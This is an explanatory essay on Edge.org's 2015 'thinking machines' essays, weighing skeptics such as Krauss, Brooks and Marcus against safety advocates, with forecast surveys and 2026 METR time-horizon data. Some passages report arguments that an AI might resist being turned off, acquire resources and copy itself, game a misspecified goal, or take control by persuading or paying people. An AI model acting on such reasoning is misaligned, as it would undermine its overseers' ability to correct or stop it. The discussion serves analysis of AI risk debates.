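# Tegmark, Tallinn and the "Too Early to Worry" Skeptics in Edge's 2015 Question on Thinking Machines

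## The 2015 Edge question and the people who answered it

*What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* is a collection of 186 short essays on artificial intelligence (AI) that the website Edge.org published in January 2015. Scientists, philosophers, artists and technologists wrote them in answer to the title question. Two contributors, the physicist Max Tegmark and the programmer Jaan Tallinn, called for AI safety research to begin immediately, meaning work on making AI systems reliably do what people intend. Others, including the physicist Lawrence Krauss, the psychologist Gary Marcus and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, held that human-level AI, or something close to it such as "thinking" or self-awareness, was a long way off. Human-level AI here means a machine that can do almost every intellectual task as well as a person. Some of these skeptics also called fear of it unfounded.

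According to *AIをどう見るか* ("How to See AI"), a study from the Japanese research institute NIRA (Kumon and Hagi, 2016), Edge grew out of the Reality Club, an informal circle of intellectuals that met mostly in New York between 1981 and 1996. John Brockman, a literary agent, moved the circle to the web and put one question a year to nearly 200 people. A press notice on Edge describes the respondents as his network of friends and clients. The psychologist Alison Gopnik, who answered in 2015, disclosed in a column that Brockman was her agent. Because the respondents came from Brockman's own network, the collection is a poor sample of expert opinion.

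Brockman introduced the 2015 question by recalling that philosophers in the 1980s had argued over whether computers could "really" think. Now, he wrote, people were asking how to deal with the AIs that many thought were arriving. He cited the philosopher Nick Bostrom on superintelligence, a machine far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, and the astrophysicist Martin Rees on humanity's "final hour". He also quoted Stephen Hawking's recent warning that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". Brundage (2015), reviewing Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* in the journal *Futures*, wrote that long-term AI risk had previously been discussed mostly in conference papers, edited volumes and journalists' books, and that Bostrom had raised the standard substantially.

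Edge had also just hosted a quarrel on the subject. In *The Myth Of AI*, a 2014 conversation, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier compared AI to a religion that serves an elite. He argued that translation programs depend on text from human translators, while whoever runs the computers collects the money. Brooks and the psychologist Steven Pinker were among the commentators. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley organisation that studies the safety of advanced AI, replied within weeks. Its *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014) described the exchange as partly a response to Bostrom's book and to remarks by Hawking and Elon Musk, and added that some participants had probably not had time to read the book.

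Brockman asked contributors to leave out science fiction and Alan Turing. He also asked, among other things, whether AIs would expect civil rights and what kind of government they would choose. He did not ask when human-level AI would arrive or when work on its safety should start, so an author's silence on either point is not evidence of a view.

The 186 responses total about 131,500 words, or about 700 each. The Marginalian (2015) and Kumon and Hagi both give the number of thinkers as 192. Four jointly written essays, three by pairs and one by a trio, explain most of the difference, since they bring the number of names to 191. The essays appeared later in 2015 as Brockman's book *What to Think About Machines That Think* (2015), with some titles changed. Tallinn's piece is called "We Need to Do Our Homework" in the book, while its online title begins *People Must Take Responsibility For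 Their Actions* (2015).

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who took part, mentions in *Edge Essay* (2015) that contributors did not see the other responses before submitting their own. Brooks therefore had no chance to reply to Tegmark, or Tegmark to Krauss, and readers have to piece the dispute together from separate essays.

### The Puerto Rico conference and the open letter

Several contributors had, however, just met at the first conference of the Future of Life Institute, held in Puerto Rico from 2 to 5 January 2015. The institute was founded in 2014, with Tegmark as president and Tallinn as a co-founder. Galef (2015) writes in *AI Conference* that the meeting was meant to bring AI builders from universities and companies together with experts in economics, law and ethics, to identify research that could help maximise AI's benefits while avoiding its pitfalls. The institute's attendee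 list, *The Future of AI* (2015), includes Bostrom, the physicist Anthony Aguirre, the machine-learning researcher Thomas Dietterich, and Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg of Google DeepMind, all of whom also wrote for Edge. Bostrom wrote his essay before the meeting, while Tegmark wrote his soon after. In *Let's Get Prepared!* (2015), Tegmark reports that the researchers there "laughed hard" at the charge that people who worry about AI do not understand computers.

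An open letter came out of the conference and collected nearly 7,000 signatures. Its basis was a research agenda, which Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, set out in full. Much of that agenda concerned machines of the day or the near future: which jobs automation would take and in what order, who is liable when a self-driving car kills someone, whether autonomous weapons can comply with humanitarian law. The computer-science part had four headings:

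- Verification: does the system satisfy its formal specification?
- Validity: was that specification the right one?
- Security: can outsiders manipulate the system?
- Control: can people still correct it once it is running?

In one example of the validity problem, a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible repeatedly dumps its container and cleans up the same dirt.

Only the long-term part of the agenda dealt with machines that surpass people at most cognitive tasks, and Russell and colleagues did not commit to a date for their arrival. They held that a non-negligible chance of such machines in the foreseeable future justified a modest investment. A computer scientist could therefore honestly sign the letter while thinking human-level AI very unlikely for decades. Tegmark complains that the media nonetheless called the letter "apocalyptic" within a day.

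### Distance and prematurity

The skeptical essays make two claims that are easily confused. The distance claim is that human-level AI is many decades or more away. The prematurity claim is that worry about advanced AI, or work on its risks, should wait. Neither implies the other. To get from the first to the second, one needs a further premise about how early safety work must begin to be ready in time. If human-level AI is sixty years away, safety work that takes twenty years can wait, but work that takes eighty is already late. A person may also think the worry is misplaced for reasons unrelated to timing.

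In three sentences of *I Could Be Wrong* (2015), the physicist Freeman Dyson says he does not expect thinking machines in the foreseeable future and concludes that, if he is right, "the whole question is irrelevant". Brooks (2015), in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*, says people grossly overestimate what machines will be able to do in the next few decades, and he also calls fears of runaway AI "not even remotely well grounded". In *What, Me Worry?* (2015), Krauss estimates that computers will take about 120 years to match the brain's energy efficiency. He says he does not share most of the current concerns, though he allows for particular caution over military command.

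Pinker belongs with them, though he argues the case more fully. "We have a long time to plan for this," he writes in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015), and he doubts that anyone will ever have enough economic reason to duplicate a human mind. He also jokes, at the forecasters' expense, that such machines are still "the standard 15-to-25 years away."

Other contributors dismissed the worry without claiming that the danger was far off. The behavioural economist Richard Thaler, in *Who's Afraid of Artificial Intelligence?*, on Edge, calls fears of a computer takeover "premature", yet says he has no basis for an opinion on whether machines can think. It bothers him that people refuse to hand over even the decisions that simple statistical models already make better, such as whom to hire or when to punt in American football. Evans (2015), in *The Great AI Swindle*, concedes that superintelligent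 machines may be dangerous but objects that other risks this century are more pressing and more probable. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, in *The Singularity* (2015), raises the case for planning now, whether the event is ten or a thousand years away, and answers that such alarms distract from a more urgent problem. The mathematician Olle Häggström found this exasperating. In his review of the book, *What I think about What to Think About Machines That Think* (2015), he complains that Dennett changes the subject without arguing the point.

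The DeepMind founders think human-level AI is some way off but still support early work on safety. Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman (2015) deny that it is just around the corner and expect the remaining problems to occupy "a generation of talented researchers". They consider the delay useful because it gives the field time to come to grips with safety and ethics, which they say everyone should already be taking very seriously. A generation is a fairly short time, though, so Aguirre may be the better example. In *The Odds On AI* (2015) he gives general-purpose AI in the near future "an unusually low probability". He also co-founded the institute that organised the Puerto Rico meeting, which shows his support for early work more clearly than the essay does.

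Bostrom (2015) writes in *A Difficult Topic* that there is little information about how far off superintelligence is, so one should spread one's probability over a broad range of dates. He wants people to work now on the control problem (for instance, how to transfer human values to software), partly for the results and partly so that able people are in place when the problem becomes clearer. Tegmark reports that most of the AI researchers at the conference gave human-level AI better than even odds within a lifetime, but he himself says only that it would be foolish to dismiss the possibility. Tallinn gives no date.

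| | Worry now is premature or unfounded | Work on the risks should start now |
|---|---|---|
| **Human-level AI is far off** | Brooks, Dyson, Krauss, Pinker | Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman; Aguirre (by his role) |
| **No claim that it is far off** | Thaler, Evans, Dennett | Bostrom, Tegmark, Tallinn |

Marcus does not fit in the table. In *Machines Won't Be Thinking Anytime Soon*, Marcus (2015) asserts as firmly as anyone that thinking machines are far off, but he says nothing about risk, so it would be a mistake to cite this essay as evidence that he opposes safety research. The journalist Rolf Dobelli is also hard to place. His title in Brockman's book, "Self-Aware AI? Not in 1,000 Years!", is about self-awareness, but according to Kumon and Hagi's summary he expected machines that extend human-style thinking within 20 to 30 years.

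Rees would have resisted this separation. In *Organic Intelligence Has No Long-Term Future* (2015) he wrote that "the divergence of view is basically about the timescale". This is partly right. In a later interview, Massive Science's *Physicist Max Tegmark explains why AI will help humanity flourish*, Tegmark granted that anyone who thinks such AI is hundreds of years away has little reason to think about it today. A timescale of centuries nearly settles the matter, because few people would suppose that the safety work needs that long, but a timescale of thirty or sixty years settles much less. The timescale also doesn't explain the position of Evans, who bases his case on the other dangers of the century.

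### Arguments about the danger itself

Much of the contributors' disagreement over whether advanced AI would be dangerous at all was about goals. Pinker holds that intelligence is the ability to find means to an end, and that the ends come from somewhere else. He argues that human despots owe their ambitions to natural selection, so an intelligent machine need not share them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at MIRI, also separates intelligence from goals but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. In a passage that Häggström quotes at length, Yudkowsky argues that because intelligence does not supply good goals, the builders must, and that what they program may not produce what they wanted. His example is a system that learns from pictures of smiling people to value smiles, and behaves well until it is capable enough to tile the universe with tiny molecular smiley faces.

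In his essay, one of 32 by computer scientists and software engineers excerpted in MIRI's *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI*, Omohundro argues that most goals bring the same sub-goals with them. A system will usually do better at its task if it prevents people from turning it off, acquires computing power and money, and makes copies of itself. If that is right, a machine can seek power without desiring it for its own sake, and Pinker's point about despots does little to address the concern. Pinker also argues that engineers will build in safeguards as they go and that progress is slow enough to let them, but that argument depends on the forecast of slow progress being right.

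Other computer scientists took positions in between. Dietterich broke an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever better machines, into four steps: the system experiments on the world, discovers new simplifying structures, designs new algorithms and computing mechanisms, and then gives those creations the autonomy and resources to repeat the process. He saw danger only in the last step and thought engineers could cap the resources, as they do when testing new devices. Peter Norvig of Google doubted that raw intelligence achieves so much, saying that a mind a thousand times faster than his own would still not have solved the Middle East's problems. Tomaso Poggio of MIT saw little reason to fear the sudden appearance of a superhuman machine but still wanted safety measures, perhaps with monitoring by an independent multinational body. Stuart Russell, co-author of the research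 agenda, thought value misalignment might even end the human species, but he also saw a more immediate reason to study it, because household robots and self-driving cars will need to share a good part of human values.

### Counting the answers

Kumon and Hagi's team divided up the essays of the 192 contributors, coded each on four scales and settled the codes over several meetings. The scales covered the kind of AI the author had in mind ("weak", good at particular functions; "strong", at human level; or "super") and whether, in the author's view, it would be realised, its effects on society would be good, and people should resist it, treat it with caution or promote it. The team counted contributors with more than one field once in each, so 192 people became 219 entries: 76 natural scientists, 68 scholars in the humanities and social sciences, 23 AI specialists, 14 IT executives or commentators,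 and 38 others.

In 56% of these entries, contributors expected AI to be realised, and in 17% they did not. Optimists outnumbered pessimists by 35% to 13%, but contributors split almost evenly on what to do, with 34% for promoting AI and 31% for caution. Caution was most common, at 44%, among those who had superintelligence in mind. Kumon and Hagi put Tegmark, Tallinn, Aguirre, Bostrom and Rees in a minority, and warned against using a majority vote to settle a question whose consequences could be irreversible.

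The 56% is much weaker evidence than it looks. The team did not check its codes with the essayists, and when an essayist in the published tables had not addressed a point, the team inferred a code from context. Worse, "realised" referred to whatever kind of AI the essay was about. The tables therefore list Krauss and Brooks with Thaler under "weak AI, will be realised, optimistic, promote", although the entry for Krauss includes his figure of 120 years. The neutral code, which covered AI that would take considerable time, would have suited him better. The tables also present Pinker's joke about 15 to 25 years as a forecast.

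None of the four scales covers when human-level AI will arrive or when safety work should begin, so the percentages cannot show how many contributors thought human-level AI was far off or safety work premature. The choice between promotion and caution also fits some essays poorly. Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman, for example, argued for both in a few hundred words.

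## Krauss's energy estimate and the forecasts for human-level AI

Most of the skeptics don't quantify their claim that human-level AI is far off, but Krauss backs it with a calculation. At the efficiency of the time, a computer with the human mind's storage and processing capability would need more than 10 terawatts, within a factor of two of all the power humanity uses. The brain uses about 10 watts. The gap is a factor of 10¹², or about 40 doublings. Krauss says that computations per watt had doubled about every three years over the previous decade, so computers would take about 120 years, until around 2135, to match the brain's efficiency. He thinks even this estimate assumes a lot, because each doubling takes a fairly radical change in technology, and 40 of them are very unlikely "without essentially changing the way computers compute".

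The arithmetic is right, but the answer depends on the 10-terawatt figure, the doubling time, and Krauss's unstated assumption that a thinking machine must use as little power as a brain.

### The 10 terawatts

Krauss cites no source for this figure. In November 2014, the most efficient supercomputer on the Green500, a ranking by energy efficiency, performed about 5 billion arithmetic operations a second per watt. At that efficiency, 10 terawatts would power about 5 × 10²² operations a second.

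That is far more than the brain seems to need. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and compared several ways to estimate the answer. One is to estimate the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce what the brain can do, and Carlsmith finds its range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second plausible. Overall, Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ is enough, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. Krauss's 10 terawatts implies fifty times as much computing as 10²¹ operations a second.

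Another of Carlsmith's methods, like Krauss's estimate, starts from the brain's energy budget. Landauer's principle in physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. At body temperature, 10 watts can power at most about 3 × 10²¹ erasures a second. If each operation erases at least one bit, a 10-watt brain cannot perform 5 × 10²² operations a second. Carlsmith does not consider this method airtight, and calls the science as a whole "very far from settled". Krauss does not say so, but he may have had in mind a detailed simulation of every neuron, which could take much more computation than matching the brain's performance.

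The table converts Carlsmith's figures into power. The supercomputer column is for a whole machine doing high-precision arithmetic. The other two columns use the peak speeds and rated power of the chips alone, at the lower precision that is enough for neural networks, so the columns are only roughly comparable.

| Operations per second | Best supercomputer of 2014 | Nvidia V100 chips (2017) | Nvidia H100 chips (2022) |
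|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ (more likely than not enough) | 200 kilowatts | 3 kilowatts | 0.7 kilowatts |
| 10¹⁷ (top of the plausible range) | 20 megawatts | 300 kilowatts | 70 kilowatts |
| 10²¹ (less than 10% likely to need more) | 200 gigawatts | 3 gigawatts | 0.7 gigawatts |

Replacing 10 terawatts with 200 kilowatts reduces the gap to a 10-watt brain from 40 doublings to about 14, and Krauss's estimate from 120 years to 43. With 20 megawatts, the gap is 21 doublings and the estimate is 63 years.

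Other hardware extrapolations from the same period differed enormously from Krauss's. Muehlhauser (2015) lists several in *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*. One, based on the roboticist Hans Moravec's method, implied that computing equal to a brain's was already available for about $3 an hour, whereas Krauss's machine would use a billion dollars of electricity an hour at ten cents a kilowatt-hour. Another gave dates between 2042 and 2087. Muehlhauser gave hardware extrapolation very little weight, partly because most AI scientists he had spoken to expected software to be the bottleneck.

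That objection also limits what we can conclude from the smaller power figures. A computer with enough operations per second still needs enough memory, and someone has to create the software. In machine learning that means training, which takes far more computation than running the finished system. In one of Carlsmith's examples, an image classifier took about a billion times as much computation to train as to classify a single image. The revised sum therefore shows that Krauss's energy figures are a poor reason for thinking human-level AI was 120 years away in 2015, but not that it was near.

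### The doubling time and the brain's frugality

The three-year doubling time has proved fairly accurate. The efficiency of the top Green500 machine rose from about 5 billion operations per second per watt in November 2014 to about 73 billion in November 2024, doubling about every 2.6 years. At that pace, 40 doublings would take about 105 years instead of 120.

The unstated assumption matters more, because efficiency determines how much a machine costs to run, and people will pay a large electricity bill for a machine that is useful enough. If its owner can supply 100 megawatts, then even accepting the 10-terawatt estimate, efficiency has to improve by a factor of 10⁵, which takes about 17 doublings, or 50 years. With a gigawatt, it takes about 40 years.

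Krauss's rate would allow only four doublings, a factor of 16, by the end of 2026. His machine would still need about 600 gigawatts, more than the average electricity consumption of the United States. Yet AI models running in ordinary data centres now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

Krauss was probably not thinking of tasks such as writing software. He wrote that computers were unlikely to become "competitive with consciousness in the near term", but he expected machines to make ever more decisions long before any became self-aware. He thought self-driving cars were "probably around the corner". On this reading, a program that writes good software does not contradict him, because nobody has shown that it is self-aware. He also expected thinking computers to need an architecture very different from existing ones.

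This makes his view consistent, but it does not support his 120-year estimate. The calculation covers storage and processing, and the essay does not connect power use to self-awareness. If the brain's processing is enough for self-awareness, the much lower power estimates apply. If self-awareness requires something else, more efficient chips will not supply it. We also can't predict when a different architecture will arrive from the efficiency trend of existing computers.

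The defence also separates the date from the risk, which depends mostly on what machines can do. Krauss gives other reasons for not worrying. He argues that people create the conditions and initial algorithms under which machines decide, and can end a partnership whose drawbacks outweigh its benefits. Even in war, he argues, a well-designed system with redundancies and safeguards need not decide worse than people do. These reasons don't depend on the 120-year figure, but they do assume that people can end the partnership. Omohundro's argument that most goals give a system a reason to avoid being turned off counts against that assumption.

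### What experts expected

Tegmark cited much earlier dates, but with little evidence. He reports better-than-even odds of human-level AI "during our lifetime" from the Puerto Rico conference, but gives neither a count nor the wording of the question. That deadline would fall around the middle of the century for Tegmark, who was then 47, and a good deal later for a graduate student. The attendees were also an unusual group, since they had chosen to spend several days on the future of AI and some, like Hassabis and Legg, were trying to build general AI themselves. *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), a review by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, warns that people who work on human-level AI are likely to be optimists about it, since optimists are the ones who find the project worth joining.

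The best survey available in 2015 gave similar dates. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, describe a poll they ran in 2012 and 2013. They asked four groups when there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a machine able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical ...". Two of the groups had attended conferences that one or both of them organised. A third, the 100 most-cited living authors in AI, is the most useful here. Its median answers were 2024, 2050 and 2070. (AI Impacts' table wrongly gives this group 2022, 2040 and 2075, which are the medians for all four groups together.)

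Only 29 of the 100 replied. Muehlhauser notes that when the researchers pressed 17 of the others, two answered, and both gave dates earlier than the group's median. Two answers are only slight evidence that those who didn't reply were no more skeptical. The respondents also disagreed widely. The mean date for a 90% chance was 2168, against a median of 2070, because some gave very late dates. Krauss's 2135 was therefore well outside typical expert opinion, though he was not alone in expecting a late date.

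Other surveys gave the skeptics clearer support. At a 2006 conference marking the field's fiftieth anniversary, about four in five of those who voted said that machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, or would never do it. The economist Robin Hanson informally asked about ten AI experts how far their own subfields had come towards human abilities in 20 years. They typically answered 5 to 10% of the way, and at that pace the full distance would take at least 200 years. In 2016, according to AI Impacts, the median date given by researchers at two leading machine-learning conferences depended on the wording of the question. It was at least 2056 when they were asked about machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people, but at least 2106 when they were asked about automating particular occupations.

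Pinker's joke about the "standard" 15 to 25 years had some basis. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) examined 95 dated predictions from between 1950 and 2012, and more than a third put AI 15 to 25 years ahead. They found no sign that the dates were converging and no difference between experts' predictions and other people's. AI Impacts later reported an error in the researchers' earlier analysis of the same data, so the comparison with non-experts deserves some caution. The sample was also narrow. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of a closely related collection came from the earliest AI scientists, a tight-knit group of futurists, and people one interviewer had questioned in 2011 and 2012.

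Experts' forecasts were not always too early. In a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists, the median estimate for human-level AI was 50 years. Grace (2015), in *A summary of AI surveys*, took the agreement among later surveys as some evidence that they were accurate, but thought it mostly showed that people in the field talk to each other and hear the same famous predictions.

Armstrong and colleagues also explain why such forecasts are hard. They distinguish "grind", progress that follows predictably from enough work and money, from "insight", which needs new ideas that nobody can schedule. As an example of insight, they ask how anyone could predict when the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, would be solved. Krauss treats thinking machines as a matter of grind in his estimate. Armstrong and colleagues warn that physicists are generally no better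 than anyone else at predicting AI, which applies to Tegmark as much as to Krauss.

Muehlhauser's own 70% interval, in October 2015, was "something like 10–120 years". Krauss's date was at the far end of that range. That was a reasonable place for it given what people knew, but the evidence did not support treating it as the likely outcome.

### Time horizons in 2025 and 2026

By 2026 there was better evidence than opinion. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. For each model, it then fits a curve that relates the chance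 of success to the human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

The figure was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that it is doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. At that pace, models would reach 2,000 hours, a working year, in about 22 months, in the autumn of 2028.

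Even forecasters who followed these measurements closely were surprised. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra guessed that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. Cotra (2026) recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that by March a new model had already reached about 12 hours, and the guess looked much too conservative. The 12-hour estimate was very noisy, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. But November's figure of 27 hours, on a different set of tasks, is close to the original guess.

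Outside checks support the trend more than the exact numbers. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, but that a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The doubling time could also be off if METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks, a possibility that remains untested. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are a factor of ten.

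A long time horizon on such tasks does not amount to human-level AI. METR says its tasks are cleaner than most real work, and its human times are closer to those of a new hire than of someone who knows the project. It also says models do substantially worse when people grade the whole result instead of running an automatic test. The November report included some tasks that call for judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

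*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam 2026) makes the sharpest criticism, comparing estimates based on METR's chart with data on work inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the chart-based estimates of task length are 33 times as high as OpenAI's data suggest for the same models, and 41 times as high as Google's. Naam derives these estimates from a separate capability index, so they are not METR's measurements, and he lists other objections to the comparison, including that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible. Still, the gap is large enough to be a good reason not to read 27 hours as 27 hours of ordinary office work. It is a much weaker reason to return to a date like 2135, since even a factor of 41 is between five and six doublings, or about a year and a half at the measured rate. Naam would reply that task lengths in the companies'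 data are growing more slowly than that.

How fast the trend continues may depend on how much AI speeds up AI research. METR (2026) thought it unlikely that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate this research. METR also spent months examining the company from the inside. Its main finding, as Mowshowitz (2026) summarises it in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was that capabilities were nonetheless advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI itself probably accounted for most of the increase. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Outsiders can check little of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic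 in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

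## Marcus and Brooks on what machines could not do

Unlike Krauss, who argued from power consumption, Marcus and Brooks argued from what the programs of 2015 could not do. Their essays are easier to check because both men gave examples.

Marcus grants that narrow applications such as chess, route planning and rough translation had advanced exponentially. But he sees "scarcely more than linear progress" in five decades towards "strong AI", meaning machines with the flexibility of human minds. He rates the smartphone assistants of 2015 as only modestly better than ELIZA, a mid-1960s program that held typed conversations by matching patterns in what people wrote. He doesn't say how he measures progress towards strong AI, however, so we can't tell whether it has been linear. Even if it has, we can't predict when strong AI will arrive without knowing the rate of progress and how much remains to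 be done.

### Three routes to strong AI

Marcus asks why enormous gains in memory and speed had achieved so little, and considers three ways in which people might eventually "solve AI":

- (a) with bigger and faster machines, the view he attributes to the futurist Ray Kurzweil;
- (b) with better learning algorithms, or even more data;
- (c) by finally understanding what evolution did when it built the human brain.

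He bets on (c). People make sense of the world from very little data, so he thinks evolution must have given them powerful "priors", or built-in expectations about the world. In his view, bigger datasets were not bringing anyone closer to understanding those priors.

Later progress mostly combined (a) and (b), and it didn't require anyone to work out the brain's priors first. In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, a new design for neural networks, and companies then trained transformers with increasing amounts of text and computing power. In *The great Generative AI unraveling* (2026), Marcus cites a report that a single family of Claude models cost $10 billion to develop.

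A talk Marcus gave a year after the essay, *Is Big Data Taking Us Closer to the Deeper Questions* (2016), helps explain what he missed. He argued that brute force would not work for language because labelled examples, sentences paired with their meanings, are expensive and the number of possible sentences is essentially infinite. Language models avoided the expense by learning to predict the next word, which is already in the text, so nobody has to label it.

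His premise about data has held up much better than his bet. Babies still learn language far more efficiently than language models do, as Wilkins (2026) reports in *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models*. In the 2016 talk, Marcus contrasted a program learning an Atari game, which has 18 possible moves at each moment and can replay the game endlessly, with a household robot, which has countless options and must not put the cat in the dishwasher "even once". By that reasoning, learning from masses of data should work well for text and badly for housework, which is roughly what happened.

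One could still argue that route (c) played a part. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, a September 2025 essay, Brooks points out that engineers built a good deal of human knowledge into the famous successes of machine learning. Image recognition relies on a type of network that Kunihiko Fukushima described in 1979, inspired by studies of cells in the visual cortex of cats and monkeys. Speech recognition uses signal processing that engineers developed to make speech understandable over the telephone. This is a fair objection to the claim that the machines learned everything from raw data, but it gives little support to Marcus's bet. Fukushima's design was already more than 35 years old when Marcus concluded that progress was slow.

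Marcus now argues that the decisive step was a return to symbols. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, published in April 2026, he applied that phrase to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and wrote that it "isn't better because of scaling". Leaked source code had shown that a central part of the agent was a 3,167-line file with 486 branch points, consisting largely of IF-THEN rules. He calls this combination of neural networks and rules neurosymbolic. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) define the approach as integrating neural networks with symbolic reasoning and consider it the most promising path to trustworthy AI.

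The leak shows that the rules exist, but not how much they contribute. Measuring that would require running the same rules with an older model, and the newer model without the rules. Hand-written rules are also a poor match for route (c), since programmers wrote them without studying the brain. Marcus could reply that the human mind itself manipulates symbols, as he argued in his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*, so adding symbols makes the machines more like it. Even so, he was wrong to bet that understanding the brain would have to come first.

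### Performance and competence

Brooks begins by saying that "think" and "intelligence" are what the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky called suitcase words, into which people pack many meanings. People use them both for performance, which is doing one task well, and for competence, which is the wider understanding that a person who did the task would have.

Brooks's first example is chess. A chess program searches through possible moves and replies, scores the positions they lead to, and picks the best move. It plays better than any human, but the only reason it can give for a move is that the opponent will have worse options afterwards. A human player can explain why a certain type of move is good and teach it to someone else. Brooks adds that the program doesn't know it is playing a game called chess.

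His second example is a program that correctly labels a photograph as a baby with a stuffed toy. A person who could label the photograph could also see where the baby is. The program has only a probability that each pixel is part of a baby, and it might give the same label to a grotesque collage of baby parts. It would be useless for telling a robot how to pick the baby up, feed it or change its diaper.

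From these examples he gets to a verdict about danger in five steps:

1. Words like "intelligence" cover both performance and competence.
2. In people the two usually go together, so we are used to inferring competence from performance.
3. In machines they come apart, so the inference fails.
4. People who make it anyway grossly overestimate what machines can do now and will do in the next few decades.
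5. Fears that AI will conquer people or make them irrelevant rest on this mistake, and so are groundless.

The first three steps are sound, and chess alone establishes the third. The fourth is weaker, because Brooks also says that researchers "have no idea" how hard it will be to add attention and spatial structure to deep learning, or how long it will take. He recalls that many researchers were wrongly sure that backpropagation, the learning algorithm behind deep learning, had no future. If researchers know this little, it is hard to be confident about the next few decades in either direction.

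The last step has two gaps. First, exposing one bad reason for a fear doesn't show that there are no good ones, and Omohundro's and Yudkowsky's arguments about goals don't start from any impressive demonstration. Second, Brooks seems to assume that a machine needs something like human competence to be dangerous. His own chess example suggests otherwise, since Kasparov lost to a machine that did not understand what chess was. A program that is very good at breaking into computers can also do great damage without understanding what a bank or a hospital is for. Marcus, who is not an enthusiast for the technology, lists a "deluge of hacks" among its harms in *Will Generative AI do more harm than good?* (2026).

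Brooks has a better case against the most extreme outcome. To take control from people and keep it, a system would have to do many different things well over a long period, cope with surprises, and keep the power stations running. A chess program can't do that, and neither can a machine that only writes good text. But the system would only need to perform well across many consequential tasks, whether or not it "really" understood them, and it could pay or persuade people to do the manual work.

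A machine's poor understanding is not always reassuring, because it can be a danger in itself. Brooks's 2018 essay *Steps Toward Super Intelligence III, Hard Things Today* describes a vision system for self-driving cars that mistook a stop sign with a few pieces of tape on it for a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit sign. Such an error could cause an accident, though that is a different danger from a runaway AI.

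### The tests in the essays

Between them, the two essays contain seven tasks specific enough to serve as tests.

| Task | Essay | Dated result | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass an eighth-grade science exam | Marcus | Aristo, from the Allen Institute for AI, scored over 90% on multiple-choice questions without diagrams (2019) | Met |
| Write an essay that passes freshman composition | Marcus | GPT-4's exam answers got higher average marks than students' at the University of Reading (2024) | Met |
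| Answer questions about a text it has translated | Marcus | ChatGPT could do both in one conversation (late 2022) | Met |
| Read what the Web says about war and plan a decent campaign | Marcus | US Army researchers had language models draft battle plans in a modified video game (2024) | Unsettled |
| Explain a chess move and teach a human player | Brooks | Four grandmasters learned new ideas from the program AlphaZero (2023) | Partly met |
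| Say where the baby is in an image | Brooks | Facebook's Mask R-CNN outlined individual people and located their joints (2017) | Met |
| Feed a baby or change its diaper | Brooks | No reliable demonstration | Not met |

Models took longer to pass the essay test than "met" suggests. In March 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored only 2 out of 5 on the Advanced Placement exam in English language. Many American colleges accept a high enough score on that exam in place of freshman composition. The University of Reading exams were in psychology, so they are an imperfect substitute for a composition test, but models have improved a great deal since then.

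A battle in a video game is too small to count as a military campaign, and nobody can judge a real campaign plan without fighting the war. Chess is also a mixed case. The grandmasters learned by studying positions that researchers had selected from AlphaZero's play, without any explanation in words. Chess websites now comment on moves in plain language, but typically one program picks the move and another describes it, which isn't quite what Brooks had in mind.

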